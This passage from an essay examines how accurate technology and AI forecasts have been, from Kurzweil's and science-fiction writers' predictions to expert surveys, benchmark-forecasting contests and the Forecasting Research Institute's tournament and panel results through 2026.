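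In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions for 2019 from the same book. The results were much worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports 12% "true", 12% "weakly true", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false". One failed prediction was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected so convincingly that a caller might seem to be in the room.

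In 2022, the engineer Dan Luu graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that an admirer had cited as evidence for the 86% figure. He could grade 59 of the predictions and found that 4 were true.

| Graders | Predictions | What counts as right | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, various years | Correct, or a year or two late | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172, for 2009 | Marks of "true" or "weakly true" | 42% |
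| Second volunteer group | 172, for 2009 | Marks of "true" or "weakly true" | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105, for 2019 | Marks of "true" or "weakly true" | 24% |
| Luu | 59, up to 2019 | True as written | 7% |

Even the same marks can give different hit rates, depending on how they are combined. Armstrong's 12% for 2019 is the share of all the volunteers' marks that were "true". Luu objected that this does not show how many predictions were true, because volunteers had skipped predictions as they pleased. He averaged the marks for each prediction instead, and only 3 of the 105 averages (3%) were closer to "true" than to "weakly true". A critic of Luu's then recalculated without the volunteers who had left large gaps. The number of averages closer to "true" was still 3, but "true" was the median mark for 6 predictions (6%) and the most common mark for 14 (13%).

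In *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*, Armstrong published the average mark and the spread for each prediction, which helps show where volunteers disagreed. One prediction was about the use of cochlear implants, which restore some hearing to deaf people. The most common mark was "true", but many volunteers chose "false" or "weakly false". They probably disagreed about how many people must have an implant before it is "widely used".

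### Karnofsky and Luu

Holden Karnofsky, then joint head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Some readers replied that people are too bad at predicting the future for such arguments to matter. In 2022 he asked the consultancy Arb Research to test this objection by checking the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three best-known science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century.

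Arb's researchers searched about a third of the nonfiction of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein for predictions. They marked each one as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss), and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5. Karnofsky looked at the predictions made for at least thirty years ahead and found that Asimov and Clarke had got about half of theirs right and Heinlein about 35%. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky called their record fine, meaning about as good as one would expect from thoughtful people making a modest effort.

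Luu came to the opposite conclusion a few months later. He graded the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all had poor records. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business forecaster Patrick Dixon 10%. O'Neill, who in 1981 expected many space colonies by about 2010, got none or almost none of his few checkable forecasts right.

Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because they chose different kinds of people. Karnofsky wanted people who were famous for something other than successful forecasts, so he picked novelists and ignored their fiction. Luu's futurists made their names by predicting great changes, and a cautious forecaster would have been less likely to get on the list. Luu also described some people who had predicted well, but he chose them from memory, which he admits could introduce bias. One, the engineer Steve Yegge, made nine predictions, mostly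 about the next five to ten years, and got about half right. Another, the economist Bryan Caplan, had won all 23 of his settled bets, largely by betting against other people's extreme claims.

Karnofsky and Luu also treat vague wording differently. Arb's graders marked one passage "unambiguously right" although it consists largely of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. Luu does not count it as a prediction. He also refuses to grade statements that something "may" happen, since no outcome could prove them false. Karnofsky leaves out near misses, while Luu counts them as failures. If a writer makes 100 predictions, of which 40 are right, 40 wrong and 20 near misses, Karnofsky's rule gives a hit rate of 50% and Luu's gives 40%. Luu concedes that the three novelists still do much better than his futurists after this correction, although he would also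 have rejected some of the hits.

Neither assessment handles easy predictions well. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told his volunteers to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so even a forecast that people will breathe oxygen would count as true. Luu thinks Kurzweil's few hits were mostly of this kind, such as the forecast that the world economy would not collapse. Arb tried to solve this problem by rating difficulty, but it is hard to judge decades later what would have surprised people at the time. Arb lowered the difficulty rating of one of Clarke's predictions after Karnofsky had chosen it as an example. Karnofsky thought the prediction was impressive and disagreed with the change.

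Luu also cares whether a forecaster was right for the right reason. Dixon predicted in 1998 that software would always be full of bugs, which has been true so far. But he thought the cause would be programmers having to keep rewriting their code for new chips, which causes hardly any bugs. Luu still counts such predictions as hits, but he trusts the forecaster's next prediction less. That seems reasonable, because a wrong theory will keep producing right answers only by luck.

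### One prediction, several grades

Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. Genetic algorithms improve a solution by making random changes and keeping the best results. By 2019 neural networks were recognising speech and translating text on ordinary phones, while genetic algorithms were much less common.

Luu marks the prediction wrong because Kurzweil joined its two halves with "and", so both had to come true. A reader commenting on Armstrong's results in 2020 agreed that the second half was wrong but thought Kurzweil deserved credit, because most people in 1999 would have dismissed the first half. Mullins's rules split a compound forecast into two, which would give one hit and one miss.

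Luu's grade is the right one for someone whose plans depended on both technologies. The reader's grade is better for someone deciding in 1999 which research to follow, since neural networks turned out to matter far more. Grading the two parts separately would be a compromise, but splitting forecasts this way can reward padding. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first claim false and the second true, so adding the claim about local roads earned Kurzweil half marks despite his failed forecast about intelligent roads.

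### Replies to Luu

Luu argues that any mark below "true" means a prediction was false as written. A critic made the common and fair objection that hit-or-miss scoring treats an event that comes a year late like one that still hasn't happened decades later. Kurzweil has less claim to this defence than most, however. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he says he began studying technological trends because so many technology companies fail through bad timing.

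Luu also distrusted Armstrong's volunteers, many of whom came from the website LessWrong. He cited a comment there about why few cars have six doors, which he considered popular but obviously wrong. Readers who traced the comment found that it had only five votes and might well be right. Nearly half the volunteers had let Armstrong publish their names, so anyone could look up what they had written and judge each of them on it.

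Another reader noticed that Luu criticises futurists for being too certain but gives no credit for predictions hedged with "may". On reflection, the reader saw no real contradiction. Saying "may" commits a forecaster to nothing, but an unsure forecaster can instead state a probability, which others can check against outcomes.

Karnofsky argued that if novelists guessing casually could get half their predictions right, people should take today's AI forecasts seriously, since researchers had spent thousands of hours on them and stated probabilities. Luu replied that adding a probability to a guess doesn't make it more accurate. He singled out Cotra's biological anchors model, whose result he thought depended mainly on a guess about future computing prices. He initially exaggerated this dependence by writing that a sixfold improvement in computing raised the model's chance of transformative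 AI from 34% to 52%. The increase needed was nearly a thousandfold, and he corrected the error after a reader pointed it out.

Later data support Luu's general point but not his example. Cotra's forecast did depend heavily on a guess, but the guess that turned out wrong was about algorithms, not computing prices.

### Information technology and space

Albright found that forecasts of computing and communication did much better than the rest, and Kott and Perconti found a similar gap in military technology. Price trends could explain why forecasts about space failed. The price of computing fell at a fairly steady rate for decades, so anyone who assumed cheaper computers was repeatedly right, while the price of reaching orbit had no such trend in the twentieth century.

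A steady trend can also make a forecaster look better than he is. Someone who predicts faster laptops, faster supercomputers and faster phones has made one prediction three times. If several of Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts depended on the same trend, their 80% hit rate reflects fewer independent successes than it seems to.

Forecasts about information technology are not always accurate either. Most of Kurzweil's predictions were about computers, and most of them failed. He and Dixon were both better at predicting prices than at predicting how people would use cheaper technology. Kurzweil was often wrong about use, as when he expected speech and gestures to replace keyboards by 2019. Dixon correctly predicted that phone lines would get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005.

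Some forecasts about space were accurate. In Mullins's study, 19 of the 28 forecasts checked from NASA's *Outlook for Space*, from the 1970s, were successful (68%), the best result for any document with more than ten checked forecasts. NASA's 1976 forecast of space technology had a success rate of 41%, also above the average. Both relied on extending trends, including trends in sensors. Satellite television, which depends on rockets as a Moon base does, was one of the best entries on Kahn and Wiener's list.

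The failed forecasts were about people living and working in space. Satellite broadcasters could sell a service as soon as the first satellite was in place, whereas O'Neill's colonists would have needed many billions of dollars before they sold anything. The need for a large early investment seems to explain these failures better than the difference between information and physical technology does.

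Human-level AI does not fit the division well either. It is information technology, but Kahn and Wiener's 80% came from forecasts like wider business use of computers, not from their entry on true AI. The AI founders' dates failed, as O'Neill's did, but less obviously. By the time people checked, computers had learned to play chess and translate text, so a generous grader could give the AI forecasts partial credit, while a forecast of a town on the Moon could get none because no such town exists.

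None of these studies contains enough forecasts of human-level AI, uploading or settlement to give a separate rate for them. Open Philanthropy picked Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigour, so the 35% may be too high for long-range forecasts in general, while Luu's list of professional futurists may give a rate that is too low. Mullins's analysis also included no forecasts more than 36 years ahead, whereas the neuroscientists who answered the 2024 survey put the emulation of a human brain about a century away.

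## Probability forecasts about AI since 2016

Since about 2016, researchers have asked people for the probability that a precisely described event will happen within a few months or years. This avoids much of the earlier guesswork, when judges of Kahn's and Kurzweil's forecasts had to decide, years later, what a vague sentence meant and how sure its writer had been. It also lets researchers test calibration on AI questions without deciding whether human-level AI has arrived.

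The model for probability forecasts about AI was a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* credits the tournament with showing that scoring forecasts can identify people and methods that clearly beat simple baselines. The paper recommends doing the same for AI, with questions that resolve in six to 24 months.

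### The milestones of 2016

AI Impacts' first survey, in May and June 2016, asked about 32 narrow milestones as well as human-level AI. The survey instructions defined a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if the laboratory chose to. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones to become feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

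The table compares the date when their averaged answers reached 50% with the first public result that seems to fit the description.

| Milestone | Forecast | Public result | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | Pluribus, July 2019 | ½ early |
| Fold laundry as fast as a shop worker | Early 2022 | None by early 2025 | At least 3 late |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | Mid-2022 | Disputed: AlphaStar, 2019 | 3 early or at least 4 late |
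| Transcribe accented speech in noise | Spring 2024 | Whisper, 2022 | 1½ early |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | Mid-2024 | Disputed: 2023 or 2024 | Up to 1 early |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | Late 2024 | Codex, 2021 | 3 early |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Late 2024 | None known | About 2 late so far |
| Beat game testers at all Atari games | Spring 2025 | Disputed: Agent57, 2020 | 5 early or at least 1 late |
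| Write a high-scoring school history essay | Early 2026 | GPT-4, 2023 | 3 early |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | Spring 2026 | Disputed: by February 2023 | At least 3 early |
| Play Go at the top level after human amounts of practice | 2034 | None known | Open |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeek, November 2025 | 24 early |

The Go question is easy to misreport because it concerned a program that had played only as many games as a top human has. AI Impacts included this limit because DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, two months before the survey opened. It told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 in Lee's lifetime.

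Several disputes are about the meaning of a single word. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of StarCraft II players in 2019 but did not reliably beat the best. DeepMind then moved on to other problems, so nobody knows how soon it could have built a system that did. Its Agent57 beat the human baseline on the 57 Atari games that researchers normally use, but these may not count as "all" Atari games. The Putnam result needs a caveat because DeepSeek's model took the 2024 exam a year after the contest, but it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human entrant scored 90.

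The table combines AI Impacts' two question formats, and the errors would be different if it used only one. Respondents who were asked how many years each milestone would take gave a median of seven years for the school essay, or mid-2023, only a few months after GPT-4 came out. They gave 8.5 years for the Go milestone, and that date has passed without the milestone being met.

### Scoring the milestones

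Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, scored all 32 milestones as of February 2023, using the answers of respondents who were asked to give years. He judged that ten had happened, while the researchers had expected about nine. He rounded each median forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, usually downwards, and got a Brier score of 0.21.

| Probability after rounding | Milestones | Happened |
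|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The six events in the top row account for 71% of the total penalty. These events are transcribing speech, writing Python, explaining moves in a game, filming a scene from a new angle, and two kinds of question-answering. Levermore concluded that AI progress in text and code had been faster than the researchers expected, and progress in games and robotics had been slower.

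Levermore calls the researchers' forecasts fairly good. That seems generous, because giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that happened, would also have scored 0.21. To test whether the researchers knew which milestones would come first, he shuffled their forecasts at random once, which produced a worse score of 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the researchers' advantage was real but smaller than in his test.

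With so few milestones, a single judgment about whether one was met can change the score noticeably. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a copy of the analysis on a discussion forum, Levermore notes that he changed his mind about StarCraft and about explaining game moves, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. The StarCraft change had no effect because the penalty for a 50% forecast is 0.25 either way. Explaining game moves had a 10% forecast, so its penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.81. GPT-4 came out two weeks after he published. OpenAI had apparently finished it by February, but Levermore did not count it because he considered only what laboratories had disclosed. If he had counted the school essay milestone as met because of GPT-4, the score would have been 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

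AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they still thought AI was years away from writing a school essay or answering easily searched factual questions.

### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, wanted forecasts with numerical answers, which can be scored with less judgment. In August 2021 his group paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Contestants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

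| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (school to professional exams) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead the program) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The two results for language models fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Hypermind's software limited how wide those distributions could be, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but does not explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, whose members could draw any distribution they liked. The 2022 result on MATH was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

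However, the timing exaggerated the surprise. Google published the MATH result on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so the 12.7% forecast would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier.

Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for the second year. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he reports that the new MATH record, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU record at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Most of the improvements Steinhardt had listed as reasons for his forecasts occurred, but he had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data. He acknowledges that two questions are too few to establish anybody's skill.

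He also changed his mind about experts. In 2022 he thought, based mostly on hallway conversations, that AI researchers had underestimated progress even more than the forecasters had. But experts did better than he expected when they gave formal forecasts with some money at stake.

### The 2022 tournament

Those formal forecasts came from a much larger tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

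The largest surprise was AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had earned 35 of the 42 points, enough for gold. The contest's own graders gave Google DeepMind's model the same score. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts had put it at 8.6%.

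*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute's summary, also gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the scores AI reached on three benchmarks. (The third, QuALITY, tests understanding of long passages.) These figures are enough to calculate a Brier score for each group. Each outcome happened, so the penalty for a forecast is the square of the difference between its probability and 1. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a probability of 0.023, so their penalty for it is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95.

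| Outcome | Superforecasters | Penalty | Experts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25.0% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.82** | | **0.58** |

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average a penalty of about 0.33 on the benchmark questions, because they asked for a score and this calculation turns each into a yes-or-no question about the score that AI actually reached. The 0.25 penalty for answering 50% to all four questions is therefore too strict a comparison. Both groups did much worse than 0.33. The four outcomes also depended on the same improvement in language models, so the groups' mistakes are closer to one large error than to four.

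Part of the experts' lead may have come from following the news. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. Steinhardt points out that they had missed the jump to 50% announced that summer, while the experts had apparently noticed it.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Neither group was biased against new technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually captured.

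Individual forecasters did not beat a simple program that extended existing trends. The median of all their forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the program. Mullins likewise found that extending a measured trend was the most successful method for long-range forecasts.

### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of benchmark scores for the end of 2025 were mostly close to the results. Epoch AI scored the answers of 421 people, about half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030.

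| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

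The starting revenue figure was several months out of date, which made the forecasts too low. But many forecasters assumed that revenue would triple at most, and tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also set up a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Members answer a new set of questions each month. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

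That makes the 2030 forecast look about five years too late, but the test is small. A reader commented that it had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added less than the rise in the best score from one to five suggests.

A second result, which does not depend on a handful of problems, concerns the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest task that AI would complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research group METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, the Forecasting Research Institute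 reports. In less than three weeks, AI had made most of the gain that experts and superforecasters expected over eight months.

One individual forecaster had similar trouble in 2026. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she reviews the predictions she made that January. By early March, her forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete was clearly too low. She at first thought AI had also disproved her prediction that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but on closer inspection she found the case ambiguous.

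In a Metaculus tournament on AI, however, Open Philanthropy found no overall tendency to expect progress too early or too late. It also found no clear pattern in the biggest misses, and no strong evidence that forecasts for about two years ahead were less accurate than those for less than a year.

### Where progress came late

Robots have fallen behind the 2016 forecasts, including those for laundry and LEGO. *Forecasting AI Progress* records that when researchers were asked about laundry again in 2019, they still put it about five years away, in 2024. Only three people answered, but they were wrong too. Companies have since shown robots folding clothes, though more slowly than a shop worker.

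Driving is a clearer case because companies publish their numbers. In 2018 Waymo, Google's sister company, announced plans for up to 20,000 driverless Jaguars within two years of the start of production, enough for a million trips a day. In 2026 it was providing about 500,000 paid rides a week, about a fourteenth of the planned rate, according to FutureSearch (2026). Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but Tesla did not open even a small service until 2025.

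Those were company targets, and FutureSearch's own probability forecasts have done better. Its central estimate for late 2026 is 750,000 rides a week, below the million that Waymo's co-chief executive named in February. It had expected paid rides in Waymo's newest car to begin around October, but they began in July. The researchers of 2016 expected machines to be able to drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2027. It is too early to judge that forecast, although driverless trucks began carrying freight in Texas in 2025.

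Benchmarks are also easier than jobs. Their problems are clearly stated, and a program can often check the answers at once, whereas an employee may have to work out what the problem is and wait months to learn whether the solution worked. Epoch AI notes that even in RE-Bench, a test designed to resemble AI research, the tasks are much tidier than the real work. One of the 2016 milestones was closer to a job. It required AI to handle telephone banking as well as human operators, without annoying customers more than they do. Its forecast date passed in 2024, and it is hard to say whether AI met the milestone. But the revenue figures are evidence that AI is useful in real work, since customers were paying for it sooner than even enthusiasts expected.

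Some forecasts of general AI moved later while benchmark scores were rising. At the end of 2024, the Metaculus community's median date for the first general AI system was about 2031. By July 2026 it was late 2032, so the expected wait was about as long as it had been a year and a half earlier. Metaculus's definition requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions, so slow progress in robotics may partly explain the change.

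### From short range to long range

The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. This is the best evidence so far on whether people who forecast next year's AI well also forecast the distant future well, and it is discouraging for readers who hope to use short-term accuracy to choose whose long-range dates to trust.

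Levermore found no evidence either way on whether good short-range forecasters are also good at long range. Nobody can yet score the estimates for 2100, so the study could test only whether accurate forecasters agree with each other about the long term, and they don't. Most of the 38 questions were unrelated to AI, and the participants were so similar in accuracy that any connection would be hard to detect.

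Accuracy on short-range questions is also likely to be only loosely connected to accuracy about when human-level AI will arrive. That date depends on how fast test scores will rise and on how high a score implies that a machine can do people's work. Short-range questions mostly test the first. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree less about future benchmark scores than about what those scores mean. Lifland expected AGI around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is decades away.

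The expert panel's forecasts show that a short-term surprise may change long-term forecasts only a little. Panel members forecast AI's importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale in mid-2025 and again nine months later. The average answer rose by 0.2 of a level among experts and 0.4 among superforecasters, and about three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one level. The median expert still forecast AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

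That question also shows how hard it is to write a long-range question that will have a clear answer. The institute avoided arguments about whether AGI exists by asking when most of the panel would agree that it does, so the answer is partly a forecast of other people's opinions. For its scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, it similarly asked what share of panelists would choose each one. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), rightly objects that the institute then reported those shares as probabilities. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% for "rapid" while believing that its probability is zero.

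The next large test comes in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.
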